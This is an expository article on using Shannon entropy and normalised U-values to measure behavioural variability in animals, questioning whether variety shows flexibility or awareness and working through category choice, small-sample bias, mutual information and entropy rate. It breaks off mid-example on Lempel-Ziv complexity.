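# Shannon entropy of responses as a measure of behavioural flexibility and a proxy for awareness

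## What the measure is and what it is taken to show

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable something is. The American mathematician Claude Shannon introduced it in the late 1940s to study communication systems, and psychologists began using it to measure behaviour almost immediately. In behaviour, it measures how evenly an animal, person or machine spreads its actions over the available options. A rat that always presses the same lever scores zero, while one that presses every lever equally often gets the highest possible score.

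The score is uncontroversial as a description of how varied an animal's responses are. But variety looks a lot like flexibility, and some researchers who study animal minds treat flexible behaviour as evidence of awareness. If both ideas are accepted, a tally of lever presses can be used as evidence that an animal is aware.

### Responses, distributions and bits

A response is any unit of behaviour the observer decides to count, such as a press on the left lever, a peck at a key or the choice of a deck of cards. The observer lists the possible responses, sorts each observed action under one of them, and works out how often each occurs. This gives the response distribution, which is the probability of each possible response. Entropy is calculated from these probabilities alone, so it takes no account of what the responses are, what prompted them or what they achieved.

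A fair coin has two "responses", heads and tails, each with a probability of one half. Finding out how a toss came out takes one yes-no question (was it heads?), so the entropy is one bit. Butler (1961), in *Psychology and Mathematics*, explained the number of bits as the average number of yes-no questions one would have to ask, so eight equally likely possibilities carry three bits. If the coin is bent so that it lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. The average can be less than one question per toss because, in a long series, one question can cover several tosses. An observer can ask whether the last five tosses were all heads, and a yes, which is more likely than not, settles all five. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because its outcome is certain.

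The maximum possible entropy rises with the number of options, so researchers often divide the measured entropy by that maximum. The result is the normalised entropy, better known in behavioural research as the U-value, which runs from 0 to 1 (the next section gives the formula). A fair coin scores 1 without being flexible or aware, so a high U-value alone does not show that something is either.

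### From chains of responses to the U-value

The U-value goes back to Miller and Frick's *Statistical behavioristics and sequences of responses* (1949), which, as its title suggests, studied the order of responses. Weiss, Ziriax and Newland (1989), in *Serial properties of behavior and their chemical modification*, credit them with demonstrating serial dependencies, in which what an animal does next depends on what it has just done, "even with the crude technology then available". They used a standard operant setting, in which an animal works a lever or key for reward.

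The same two psychologists also analysed the behaviour of rats in a Skinner box, a chamber with a lever and a food dispenser. They covered the periods before and during training, and extinction, when the food stops coming. Reznikova (2023) recounts in *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour* that they used redundancy to measure how stereotyped the rats' behaviour was. Butler calculates redundancy by dividing the actual uncertainty by the maximum possible and subtracting the result from one. He calls this an "index of behavioral stereotypy" when it is applied to behaviour. The U-value is the same kind of ratio without the subtraction, so it falls as redundancy rises. The early researchers wanted to know how repetitive behaviour was, which did not require a theory of awareness.

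Butler also reports that in certain simple situations, human behaviour depended on its own past further back in time than animal behaviour did, so humans counted as more stereotyped and predictable on his index. He gives no figures and does not name the experiments, and his index counts dependence on earlier responses, which the U-value leaves out. Still, the result should concern anyone who hopes to rank minds by their unpredictability, because remembering and following a pattern makes a person count as more predictable on such an index.

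The modern use of the U-value grew out of research on whether reward can make behaviour more variable. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, trace that research to Page and Neuringer's 1985 experiments, in which pigeons earned food for pecking sequences that differed from their recent ones. *An Analysis of U-Value as a Measure of Variability* cites thirteen studies that used the measure between 1985 and 2013, and describes it as the most common choice where researchers can count how often each response occurs. The measure appeals to researchers partly because it is easy to compute.

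Miller and Frick studied sequences of responses, but the U-value uses only the overall frequency of each response. An animal that presses four keys in strict rotation therefore scores 1, the maximum, even though each press can be predicted from the one before.

The name of the result also varies. *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* uses the same formula to measure "choice stochasticity", or randomness, alongside counts of how often participants abandoned an option that had just been rewarded and how often they stuck with one that had just failed. One laboratory can therefore interpret a high score as healthy variability while another interprets the same score as erratic choice, and the calculation alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

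### Varied, therefore flexible, therefore aware

The inference goes from highly varied responses to flexible behaviour, and then from flexible behaviour to awareness. These two steps come from different groups of people.

Researchers who compute U-values mostly limit their claims to variability and don't address awareness. Nergaard and Holth, for instance, ask whether reward acts on variability itself or whether varied behaviour is a by-product of reward and extinction acting on many separate responses.

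The inference from flexibility to awareness comes from cognitive ethology, the study of animal minds through behaviour. The zoologist Donald Griffin suggested that consciousness evolved because it allows adaptively flexible behaviour. *Consciousness and Self in Animals* (Bekoff, 2003) sets out the argument that, if this is so, flexible behaviour is evidence of consciousness. Griffin (2004) listed examples of "versatile behavior suggestive of conscious thinking", including crows that make tools creatively and monkeys that sometimes know what they know. None of these examples is about spreading responses evenly, and a crow that makes the right tool every time would have low entropy over tools.

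Marc Bekoff, a biologist who studies animal behaviour, also links flexibility to consciousness. He had no doubt that his dog Jethro was conscious, in the sense that Jethro was aware of his world and could adapt his behaviour to new situations. Bekoff suggests that flexibility might matter because an organism that cannot detect when its picture of the world is wrong can make only limited adjustments when something unusual happens. He therefore relates flexibility to monitoring one's own performance. He also values a related proposal by Piggins and Phillips because researchers can test it. They propose that the neural machinery of awareness uses energy, so animals in variable environments should evolve more of it than animals in stable ones.

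Bekoff ties flexibility to degrees of perceptual consciousness, which is awareness of one's surroundings, but declines to extend it to awareness of oneself. Even the most flexible species, he writes, is not necessarily more self-aware "than those that show less variability in behavior". He starts the sentence with flexibility and ends it with variability, as if the two were interchangeable. By changing words like this, a writer can move from varied behaviour to flexible behaviour without arguing for the step.

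### What behavioural flexibility means

Brown and Tait (2014), in *Behavioral Flexibility*, define flexibility as adaptive change in an animal's behaviour in response to changes in its external or internal environment. The animal stops or modifies what it was doing and starts something else. Their definition includes both changes that are little more than reflexes and changes that anticipate events. *Behavioral flexibility in an invasive bird is independent of other behaviors* uses a narrower definition, in which an animal uses what it has learned to change its preferences as circumstances change. Both definitions require that circumstances change and that the behaviour change to suit them. Response entropy measures neither, so it is not equivalent to flexibility.

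Researchers use "behavioural flexibility" more loosely than these definitions suggest. Lea, Chow and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral flexibility*, counted 1,867 publications with the term in their title, abstract or keywords by the end of 2018, and found that authors meant different things by it. The earliest significant use they found was by Poirier, who applied it to langur monkeys whose troops ate different foods, partly because of learned traditions about which foods were acceptable. Later authors have used the term for any adjustment to local conditions, for skill at getting food out of puzzle boxes, and for the rate at which a species invents new ways of feeding, which tends to be higher in species with large brains for their body size.

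The most widely used test of behavioural flexibility is reversal learning. An animal learns that food is always behind one door, say the left, and then the experimenter moves the food to the right. An animal that switches quickly counts as flexible. Suppose the test runs for fifty trials with food on the left and fifty with food on the right. A bird that learns and relearns quickly will choose each door about half the time, for an entropy close to one bit. A bird that ignores the food and picks doors at random will also score about one bit, so the entropy does not distinguish it from the quick learner. It does distinguish both from a bird that always chooses the left door, which scores zero.

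Researchers check whether even reversal learning is a valid measure of flexibility. *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts to validate measures* describes tests of whether a great-tailed grackle performs consistently from one reversal to the next, and whether its performance matches how quickly it switches between ways into a puzzle box. The U-value would need at least as much checking before anyone used it this way.

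Low entropy does not prove rigidity either. Lea and colleagues describe a field study of 28 individually marked oystercatchers, shorebirds that have three distinct techniques for opening mussels. All but one used a single technique, so their entropy over techniques was zero. But later work showed that oystercatchers tend to move from stabbing to hammering as they grow older, and that the usual technique at each age is the one associated with higher fitness. This is adaptive change, but it is too slow to detect in a short period of observation. In some species, consistent behaviour is beneficial. Female shags (diving seabirds) that foraged more consistently tended to hatch their eggs earlier and to be in better condition.

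The best case for a connection between variety and flexibility comes from Lea and colleagues' own model, which separates what an animal knows from what it does. The model represents knowledge as the strength of each possible response, and flexibility as a parameter in the function that turns those strengths into response probabilities. Two animals with identical knowledge can then have different response distributions because one is more flexible. In simulations, changing the parameter reproduced some of the effects that other researchers had attributed to flexibility. Flexibility can therefore affect entropy, but it is difficult to infer flexibility from entropy because the distribution also depends on the response strengths. An animal that has learned nothing, and for which every response is equally strong, may spread its choices as widely as a flexible one.

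*Cognitive reserve and adaptive resilience* defines flexibility more broadly, to include shifting strategies, exploring alternatives, updating behaviour when the rules change, and inhibiting responses that do not work. Broader definitions like this one do little to clarify how entropy relates to flexibility, because exploring alternatives would normally raise entropy, while inhibiting useless responses would normally lower it.

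### Functional and felt awareness

"Awareness" is equally hard to define. Functional awareness is the ability to register, store and use information to guide goal-directed action. In *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2025) start from a similar clinical sense of the word, in which it means a capacity to process information, hold it in short-term memory and possibly retrieve it later. They point out that unconscious processing could meet that description, so they add the condition that the information is used intentionally to achieve goals.

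Felt awareness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to be in pain or to see red. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. Chittka (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, uses "consciousness" in roughly this sense and says that there can still be no formal certainty that insects have it.

An animal that passes a reversal test is using information about where the food is to get the food, so inferring functional awareness from learned flexibility requires few further assumptions. Inferring it from flexibility in Brown and Tait's wider sense requires more, because their definition includes near-reflexes. Whether the animal also has felt awareness is disputed. Evers and colleagues note that some researchers reject the distinction between functional and felt awareness, and treat experience as nothing more than having information available for thought and action.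 Evers and colleagues themselves suggest that the intentional use of information may point to some subjective experience, and that a system which also attaches value to the information is capable of it. Anyone who thinks a system could do all this without feeling anything will disagree.

Evers and colleagues describe an attempt by Irwin to score consciousness from behaviour. Irwin studied twelve animal species and sorted their behaviour into volitional, interactive and egocentric kinds. He measured the frequency, variety and dynamism of each kind and arranged the results as a "consciousness profile" for each animal. Of these three measures, variety is the closest to response entropy. Evers and colleagues leave open whether such profiles capture dimensions of consciousness or only of cognition.

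Others doubt that behaviour can be evidence of awareness at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* quotes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who regards verbal report as the gold standard and warns against "nonverbal behavioral guesstimates". It also quotes the animal welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins, who says the explanatory gap between brain and experience is "as wide as ever". Edward Wasserman, who has studied pigeons for more than forty years, is similarly sceptical in Nautilus' *The Evolutionary Arc From Pigeon Brains to Machine Consciousness*. His pigeons learn conceptual tasks that he says would thwart most people, but he thinks they succeed by trial and error, repeating actions that bring a reward and stopping those that do not.

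## Computing and normalising the entropy

For example, a rat in a chamber with four levers might press lever A 40 times, lever B 20 times, and levers C and D 10 times each in one session. Dividing each count by the total of 80 presses gives a response distribution of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

The formula to apply next comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948):

H(R) = −Σ p log₂ p

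Here p is the probability of a response, and Σ is an instruction to work out p log₂ p for every response and add up the results. The logarithm is −1 for a probability of 0.5, −2 for 0.25 and −3 for 0.125, and the minus sign in front makes the total positive. For the rat, this gives:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits

The same figure is the average number of yes-no questions needed to guess each of the rat's presses, if the questions are chosen well. The best first question is "Was it A?", which identifies the press half the time. "Was it B?" identifies half of the remaining presses, and "Was it C?" settles the rest. The guesser therefore needs one question for A, two for B and three for C or D, an average of 1.75 questions per press.

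The largest possible entropy for four responses is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which the rat would reach by pressing all the levers equally often. Dividing 1.75 by 2 gives a normalised entropy, or U-value, of 0.875.

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of responses. For the rat this is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, so its presses are as unpredictable as those of an animal that uses about 3.4 levers equally. The effective number is easier to interpret than the U-value because it is proportional to the number of levers used equally, so an animal that uses eight has twice the effective number of one that uses four. In *An Analysis of U-Value as a Measure of Variability*, Kong, McEwan, Bizo and Foster ask whether a U-value of 0.45 reflects half the variability of a U-value of 0.9. With 16 possible responses, 0.9 corresponds to about 12 effective responses and 0.45 to about 3.5, so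 on this scale the lower value reflects less than a third of the variability.

A lever that the rat never presses has a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual rule that 0 log 0 counts as 0, so unused responses add nothing to the entropy. Natural logarithms give the entropy in nats instead of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the rat's 1.75 bits are about 1.21 nats. The U-value is the same in either unit, provided that its numerator and denominator use the same base.

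### Choosing the categories

Once an observer has chosen the list of possible responses, the rest is arithmetic, but two careful observers can choose different lists. The table shows the same 80 presses scored in four ways.

| How the observer scores the presses | Proportions | Entropy (bits) | U-value | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four levers, counted separately | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 3.4 |
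| Levers C and D merged into one category | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Presses on A split equally into hard and soft | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 2.25 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| A fifth lever available but never pressed | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125, 0 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 3.4 |

The rat's behaviour is the same in every row, yet its U-value ranges from 0.75 to 0.97. Merging C and D lowers the entropy but raises the U-value.

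The observer also has to decide how long a response is. In *Persistence and Relapse of Reinforced Behavioral Variability*, Galizio, Frye and colleagues had pigeons peck four times across two keys and treated each run of four pecks as one response, which gives 16 possible responses. A pigeon that always pecked left, right, left, right would have a U-value of 1 if the observer counted single pecks, but 0 if the observer counted runs of four.

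Longer units can also make animals look better at varying their responses. Nergaard and Holth describe an experiment in which Page and Neuringer lengthened the required sequence from four pecks to six and then eight. The pigeons more often met the requirement to vary, although variability within the sequences did not change significantly. With two keys there are 16 possible sequences of four pecks but 256 of eight, so a long sequence is less likely to repeat a recent one by chance.

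Observers of freely moving animals have even more latitude. Zoo researchers use Shannon entropy, which they call Shannon's diversity index, as a possible sign of good welfare. They calculate it from an ethogram, a list of defined behaviours. Miller, Vicino and colleagues (2020) review this work in *Behavioral Diversity as a Potential Indicator of Positive Animal Welfare* and warn against directly comparing scores from different ethograms.

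Their review contains an example of what may go wrong otherwise. In one study of cheetahs, animals with more diverse behaviour had lower levels of stress-hormone products in their droppings. A second study of cheetahs found the opposite. Miller and colleagues point out that the second study counted rest as one of the behaviours, and rest was very common. (They also mention another possible reason, which is that one study covered several locations and the other only one.)

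Counting rest as a behaviour can reverse the ranking of two animals. Suppose one cheetah rests for 90% of the observations and divides the remainder evenly among four active behaviours. Another rests for only 20%, but spends 70% of its active time on one behaviour and 10% on each of the other three. With rest included, the first cheetah scores 0.67 bits and the second 1.81. Without it, the first scores 2 bits and the second 1.36. Miller and colleagues recommend leaving out rest and abnormal repetitive behaviour such as pacing. They add that the index seems fairly robust when the list contains only behaviour typical of the species. That advice suits a welfare measure, but someone studying flexibility might have good reason to include pacing, since an animal that paces all day is not behaving flexibly.

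The observer should choose the response categories before looking at the data, because an observer who keeps adjusting them until two groups differ will usually succeed. In *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, Paninski (2003) makes choosing them in advance a condition of his mathematical results on how well researchers can estimate entropy.

### Responses available and responses used

The U-value is the entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of available responses. One could instead divide by the logarithm of the number of responses the animal used. Kong and colleagues cite a 2012 paper in which Barba questioned whether it is right to count every available response when an animal uses only some of them.

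Both divisors are valid, but they can give very different results. A rat that splits its presses equally between two of 16 levers has an entropy of 1 bit. Dividing by log₂ 16 gives 0.25, which is low because the rat ignored most of its options. Dividing by log₂ 2 gives 1, the maximum, because the rat used its two chosen levers equally.

Normalising by the number of responses used can lower an animal's score when it tries something new. Suppose a rat with four levers presses two of them 50 times each and then presses a third once. Its entropy rises from 1 bit to 1.07, as it should. The U-value based on the four available levers also rises, from 0.50 to 0.54. But the version based on levers used drops by about a third, from 1 to 0.68, because the divisor has gone from log₂ 2 to log₂ 3. Normalising by the number available is therefore the better default for measuring flexibility. When that number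 is unknown, the effective number of responses avoids the problem because it needs no divisor.

Normalising by the number of available categories still leaves an ambiguity, which Kong and colleagues explored with simulated data. They put 300 responses into one of 16 possible categories, then spread them evenly over two, and so on up to 16. They report a U-value of 0.753 for eight categories. The formula gives exactly 0.75 (log₂ 8 / log₂ 16 = 3/4), so the extra 0.003 is presumably a rounding error.

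They then point out that uneven use of more categories can produce the same value. An animal that makes 49% of its responses in one category and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15 also scores about 0.75, even though it uses every category and the first animal never uses half of them. The effective number of categories is about eight for both, so it does not distinguish them either.

Kong and colleagues suggest reporting how far each U-value falls below the maximum for the number of categories used. With ten categories in use, the maximum is about 0.83, so an animal scoring 0.753 is 0.08 below it. With all 16 in use, the same score is about 0.25 below the maximum of 1. This distance separates the even animal from the one with a favourite, but it is as sensitive to stray responses as normalising by the number of categories used. For the rat that pressed a third lever once, that press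 would raise the distance from zero to about 0.26. The distance also doesn't settle which animal is more variable, and Kong and colleagues accept that this can be a subjective judgement.

In another set of simulations, Kong and colleagues kept the behaviour fixed and changed the number of options. They spread 120 responses evenly over 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 categories and increased the number of categories available to 30. With four categories in use, the U-value falls from 1 when four are available to 0.51 when 15 are and 0.41 when 30 are. An experimenter can therefore more than halve an animal's score by adding levers that it ignores. For even use, the U-value is the logarithm of the number of categories used divided by the logarithm of the number available, so it falls smoothly as categories are added. This means there is no boundary proportion at which the curve changes shape, a possibility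 Kong and colleagues raised because the curve for four categories was steeper than the others.

One of their remarks is wrong. They imagine asking someone to produce sequences of eight key presses on three keys, which gives 3^8, or 6,561, possible sequences. They write that if the person produced 3,000 sequences, the U-value would be "very low" even if all 3,000 were different. But the U-value would be log 3000 divided by log 6561, or about 0.91, which most researchers would call high. Because logarithms compress large numbers, leaving more than half the possible sequences unused lowers the score by less than a tenth. A person choosing completely at random would repeat some sequences by chance and score about 0.88 on average.

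Their worry is justified for shorter sessions, though. Someone who produced 100 sequences, all different, could score no more than 0.52, so a low score would reflect the length of the session rather than anything about the person.

### Why small samples make behaviour look less varied

Short sessions generally lead to underestimates of entropy. If you toss a fair coin twice, the tosses will match half the time, and the estimated entropy will be zero because only one outcome occurred. The other half of the time, you will get one head and one tail, and the estimate will be 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore half a bit, although the true entropy is 1 bit.

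Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, explain that a small sample contains too few rare events, or none, so the distribution looks less spread out than it is. Paninski shows that entropy calculated directly from observed frequencies is too low on average unless one response is certain. More data always reduces the error when the categories stay the same.

Galizio and colleagues tested how much the number of trials could affect their pigeons' U-values. They used a random number generator to simulate sessions of 1 to 100 trials with 16 possible sequences. Although the simulated behaviour was as variable as possible, its U-values were low when there were few trials. They judged that the number of trials made relatively little difference above about 25. That cut-off is rather generous, because exact calculation gives a random responder with 16 options an average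 U-value of 0.70 after 10 trials, 0.87 after 25 and 0.97 after 100.

This was a practical problem because their experiment included extinction, when animals respond much less. A pigeon that varied its responses as much as before, but completed 10 trials instead of 100, would appear to have become more repetitive. Galizio and colleagues therefore pooled the trials from five sessions before calculating each U-value, and dropped any five-session block with 25 trials or fewer.

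Knowing the direction of the bias can also make a result more convincing. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) trained six rats on a row of five levers, of which only the middle one earned milk. The entropy of the rats' presses ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 bits during training and from 1.1 to 2 bits during extinction. It rose for every rat, although the rats were pressing far less. Because small samples bias entropy downward, the drop in presses cannot explain the rise.

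The best-known correction is the Miller-Madow correction, which adds an estimate of the missing entropy:

(K − 1) / 2N nats, or (K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

K is the number of responses with a probability above zero and N is the number of observations. With 16 responses and 100 observations, the correction is 15/200, or 0.075 nats. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to 0.108 bits. A measured entropy of 3.50 bits becomes 3.61, and the U-value goes from 0.875 to 0.90.

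K is difficult to choose. If the animal used only ten of the 16 responses, the observer has to decide whether it would never use the other six or just hadn't used them yet. Taking K as 10 instead of 16 reduces the correction from 0.108 bits to 0.065. Paninski's version uses the number of different responses observed, which is too low when the sample is too small. The correction can also overshoot. If an animal's 100 responses happened to fall almost perfectly evenly over the 16 options, its corrected U-value would be slightly above 1, the maximum for a true U-value.

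These issues matter little when there is plenty of data per category, but when there is very little, the correction hardly helps. If someone produces 50 sequences at random from the 6,561 possible ones, the true entropy is 12.7 bits, but the uncorrected estimate cannot exceed 5.6 bits. The Miller-Madow correction adds at most about 0.7 bits, leaving the estimate more than 6 bits too low. Another common method, the jackknife, recalculates the entropy with each observation left out in turn and extrapolates from the change. Paninski calculates that in this extreme case it removes only about twice as much of the error as Miller-Madow.

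He also gives an upper limit on the bias of ln(1 + (K − 1)/N) nats. For 16 responses and 100 observations the limit is 0.20 bits, so sampling bias alone cannot explain a difference of half a bit between two such conditions. An observer can calculate this limit before the experiment to check whether the planned number of trials is enough.

Paninski found that ordinary confidence intervals drastically understate the error when data are scarce, because the estimates are all too low but vary little from sample to sample. With 500 equally likely responses and 100 observations, for example, the true entropy is about 9 bits but no estimate can exceed 6.6, so the interval will be narrow and miss the true value.

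### Why small samples make noise look like responsiveness

A small sample makes an animal's behaviour look less varied than it is, and can also make the animal look more responsive to its situation. Mutual information measures this responsiveness. It is the part of the response entropy that the situation accounts for, and equals the total entropy, H(R), minus the conditional entropy, H(R|S).

Both estimates are too low, but the conditional entropy is usually further off because the observer has to divide the data by situation and calculate a separate entropy for each part. With 100 trials and four signals, the total entropy is based on all 100 trials, while each separate entropy is based on only about 25. Subtracting the conditional entropy from the total entropy therefore usually gives a difference that is too high.

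Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, worked out the size of the error for the case in which every response can occur in every situation. It is approximately:

(S − 1)(R − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Here S is the number of situations and R is the number of responses. With four signals, 16 responses and 100 trials, the formula gives 45/138.6, or 0.32 bits. An animal that ignored the signals would therefore appear to get about a third of a bit of information from them. The approximation is poor at 25 trials per signal, and the exact average for an animal that responds at random is nearer 0.4 bits. Panzeri and Treves were writing about recordings from brain cells, where they say the error is occasionally as large as the quantity researchers are trying to measure.

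According to *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus*, the crucial ratio for correcting the bias is the number of trials per stimulus to the number of different responses. Total sample size is therefore a poor guide to whether there are enough data. The ratio is 25 to 16, or about 1.6, in the example with four signals, and its median in the whisker recordings was 18.75.

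A shuffled control is the most direct check. The observer randomly re-pairs the same signals and responses to remove any real connection between them, then recalculates the mutual information. Whatever remains is due to sampling. In *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, a study of cells in the brain's memory system, the researchers shuffled their data 100 times for each cell and used the average shuffled value to estimate the bias. They counted a cell as informative only if its real value was higher than all 100 shuffled values. The same procedure works for an animal and a set of signals.

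Shuffling is better for showing that some responsiveness exists than for measuring how much. Consider an animal that responds perfectly, with a different response to each of four signals. In the real data, only four of the 16 combinations of signal and response ever occur. Shuffling fills in the other 12, so the shuffled data have a larger bias than the real data, and subtracting that bias removes too much. Panzeri and Treves identify this flaw, and *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* likewise reports that subtracting the shuffled value gives slight underestimates when the true information is high. The correction is less biased when the true information is low, which is also when it matters most and when an observer needs to know whether an animal is responding at all.

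The perfect responder is also an exception to the upward bias. Paninski points out that estimates of mutual information, commonly said to be always too high, can be too low when each situation allows only a few of the possible responses. Panzeri and Treves's fuller formula, which counts only the combinations that can occur, gives an error of about −0.02 bits for the perfect responder with 100 trials. Small samples therefore raise the estimate for animals that respond at random far more than they lower it for animals that respond perfectly.

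### Checks and reporting

Shuffling the responses does not change H(R), because the counts stay the same. The equivalent check for plain entropy is to simulate a random responder with the same number of options and trials, as Galizio and colleagues did, and compare the animal's score with the simulated ones. A random responder with 16 options would average a U-value of 0.70 over 10 trials. The same value over 100 trials would show a clear preference for some responses. Gehlen and colleagues still needed simulations of unrelated variables after applying a correction based on Miller-Madow.

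The simplest precaution when comparing two conditions is to use equal sample sizes. If an animal made 400 responses before a change and 60 after it, the observer can draw 60 at random from the 400, calculate their entropy, and average the result over many such draws. The two estimates then have similar but not identical biases, because the bias also depends on the distribution of responses. For mutual information, the number of trials in each situation should also match.

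Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole sessions or whole animals rather than single responses, because an animal's successive responses are rarely independent. They are worth reporting only once the bias is small or the observer has accounted for it, for the reason Paninski gives.

Published studies are often too vague for these checks. Miller and colleagues found that many studies of zoo animals gave index values only in graphs that were impossible to read precisely. Reported values can also be hard to interpret. Their review lists scores of 0.03 to 0.20 for cheetahs and 3.22 to 3.69 for ghost bats. A score of 3.69 corresponds to about 40 equally common behaviours with natural logarithms, but only about 13 with base 2. The review prints one formula with natural logarithms and another with an unspecified "log", and the second has a minus sign that would make every score negative.

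The term "U-value" does not always mean normalised entropy. Galizio and colleagues divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of possible sequences, so their U-values run from 0 to 1. Benavides and colleagues use the term for entropy in bits, without normalising it, so their U-values run from 0 to about 2.3 for five levers. A U-value of 1 is therefore the maximum in Galizio's pigeon experiment but less than half the maximum in Benavides's rat experiment.

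A report of the measure should therefore state:

- what counted as a response, whether the unit was a single action or a sequence, and which behaviours the observer left out;
- how many responses were available, how many the animal used, and the count for each;
- the formula, including the base of the logarithm and the divisor;
- the number of observations in each condition, and in each situation if the report gives mutual information;
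- any pooling of sessions, any correction for bias and the value before correction;
- an interval, what the observer resampled to get it, and the result of the shuffled or simulated control.

Kong and colleagues would add a measure of the order of responses, since the U-value ignores it. If there is room for only one of these items, it should be the counts, because readers can use them to recalculate the entropy with any base, divisor or correction. An adequate entry for the rat with four levers would be "80 single presses in one session; four levers available, all used (40, 20, 10 and 10 presses); H = 1.75 bits, or 1.78 with the Miller-Madow correction; U = 0.875 before correction, dividing by log₂ 4."

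## Separating fixed sequences, responsiveness and noise

Animals that behave quite differently can have the same entropy, so even a perfect estimate may not distinguish them. Five simple machines illustrate this. Each receives a long series of signals, drawn independently and with equal probability from the numbers 1 to 4. After each signal, the machine presses one of four numbered buttons, and the correct button is the one that matches the signal.

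- The constant responder always presses button 1.
- The cycler presses 1, 2, 3, 4 and then starts again, whatever the signals are.
- The random responder picks a button at random each time.
- The matcher always presses the correct button.
- The mismatcher always presses the next button up, so it answers signal 1 with button 2 and signal 4 with button 1.

Real animals make mistakes, so the table also includes a noisy matcher, which presses the correct button 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. The entropies are long-run values in bits.

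| Machine | Response entropy, H(R) | Entropy given the previous response | Entropy given the signal | Mutual information, I(S;R) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant responder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Cycler | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Random responder | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Matcher | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Mismatcher | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Noisy matcher | 2 | 2 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 80% |

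Response entropy distinguishes only the constant responder from the other machines. The others all have 2 bits, the maximum for four buttons, and therefore a U-value of 1. Response counts alone can't distinguish the machine that is always right from the one that is always wrong, or either from a machine whose responses don't depend on the signals.

Each of the other columns separates some of the machines. The cycler can be identified once the observer knows its previous response, because its next press is then certain. Mutual information separates the machines that respond to the signal from those that don't, but it gives the matcher and the mismatcher the same score. Only the success rate separates those two. The success rate is not enough by itself either, because the constant responder, the cycler and the random responder are all right a quarter of the time.

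### Checking the order of responses

The cycler is the easiest of these machines to detect, because the observer needs only the ordered list of presses. Kong and colleagues made the same point with simulated data in *An Analysis of U-Value as a Measure of Variability*. They distributed 100 responses over four categories in four ways. "One" put every response in a single category. "Repeat" put 25 responses in the first category, then 25 in the second, and so on. "Cycle" ran through the four categories in order, repeatedly. For "Random", a computer picked each category at random.

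Repeat and Cycle both had a U-value of 1.0. Random had 0.98, and ten further random sets ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. The two rigid patterns scored slightly higher because they used the categories exactly equally, which random sequences rarely do.

Kong and colleagues suggest counting pairs of responses instead of single ones in experiments that reward variability. Four categories give 16 possible pairs, from 11 to 44. An animal that cycles through four levers produces only the pairs 12, 23, 34 and 41, so rewarding it for using different pairs would discourage cycling. Counting pairs also works as a measurement. Over pairs, the U-value of Cycle drops from 1 to 0.50 and that of Repeat drops to about 0.55, while a random sequence of the same length still averages about 0.97.

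A longer routine can defeat this check, however. Suppose an animal repeats these 16 presses without end:

1 1 2 1 3 1 4 2 2 3 2 4 3 3 4 4

Each of the 16 possible pairs occurs exactly once per round, counting the pair formed by the last press and the first press of the next round. The animal's U-value is therefore 1 for both single presses and pairs, although its behaviour is as rigid as the cycler's. The previous press alone does not help to predict the next one, but the previous two together determine it.

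### Entropy rate

The entropy rate accounts for routines of any length. The observer calculates the entropy of single presses, then of pairs, triples and longer blocks, and notes how much it rises at each step. The rise from pairs to triples, for example, is the unpredictability of a press when the two before it are known. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues show that these rises never get larger as the blocks get longer, provided the statistics of the behaviour do not change over time. The value they settle at is the entropy rate.

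The random responder's entropy is 2 bits for single presses, 4 for pairs and 6 for triples. Each extra press adds 2 bits, so the entropy rate is 2 bits per press. The cycler's entropy is 2 bits for blocks of every length, because a block can start at only four places in the cycle, so presses after the first add nothing. The 16-press routine matches the random responder for single presses and pairs, with 2 and 4 bits, but its entropy stays at 4 bits for triples, which shows that it isn't random.

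An observer who analysed nothing longer than pairs of presses would have estimated that routine's unpredictability at 2 bits per press, when the true figure is zero. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes the general problem that regularities an observer misses appear as randomness, particularly in small data sets.

Long blocks need a lot of data. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues set the maximum block length by a rule that the block length times the number of possible blocks of that length should not exceed the number of responses times the normalised entropy rate. For a random responder with four buttons, blocks of three need at least 192 presses, blocks of four need 1,024 and blocks of five need 5,120. A less random animal needs more presses because each press adds less new information. An ordinary session of a few hundred presses therefore supports blocks of two or three.

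### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Lempel-Ziv complexity avoids the choice of block length. The observer reads the sequence from left to right and ends the current chunk as soon as it forms a pattern that has not appeared before. The next chunk starts at the following response, and the complexity is the total number of chunks. (An earlier appearance of a pattern may overlap the current chunk.)

The cycler's presses divide like this:

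1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 …

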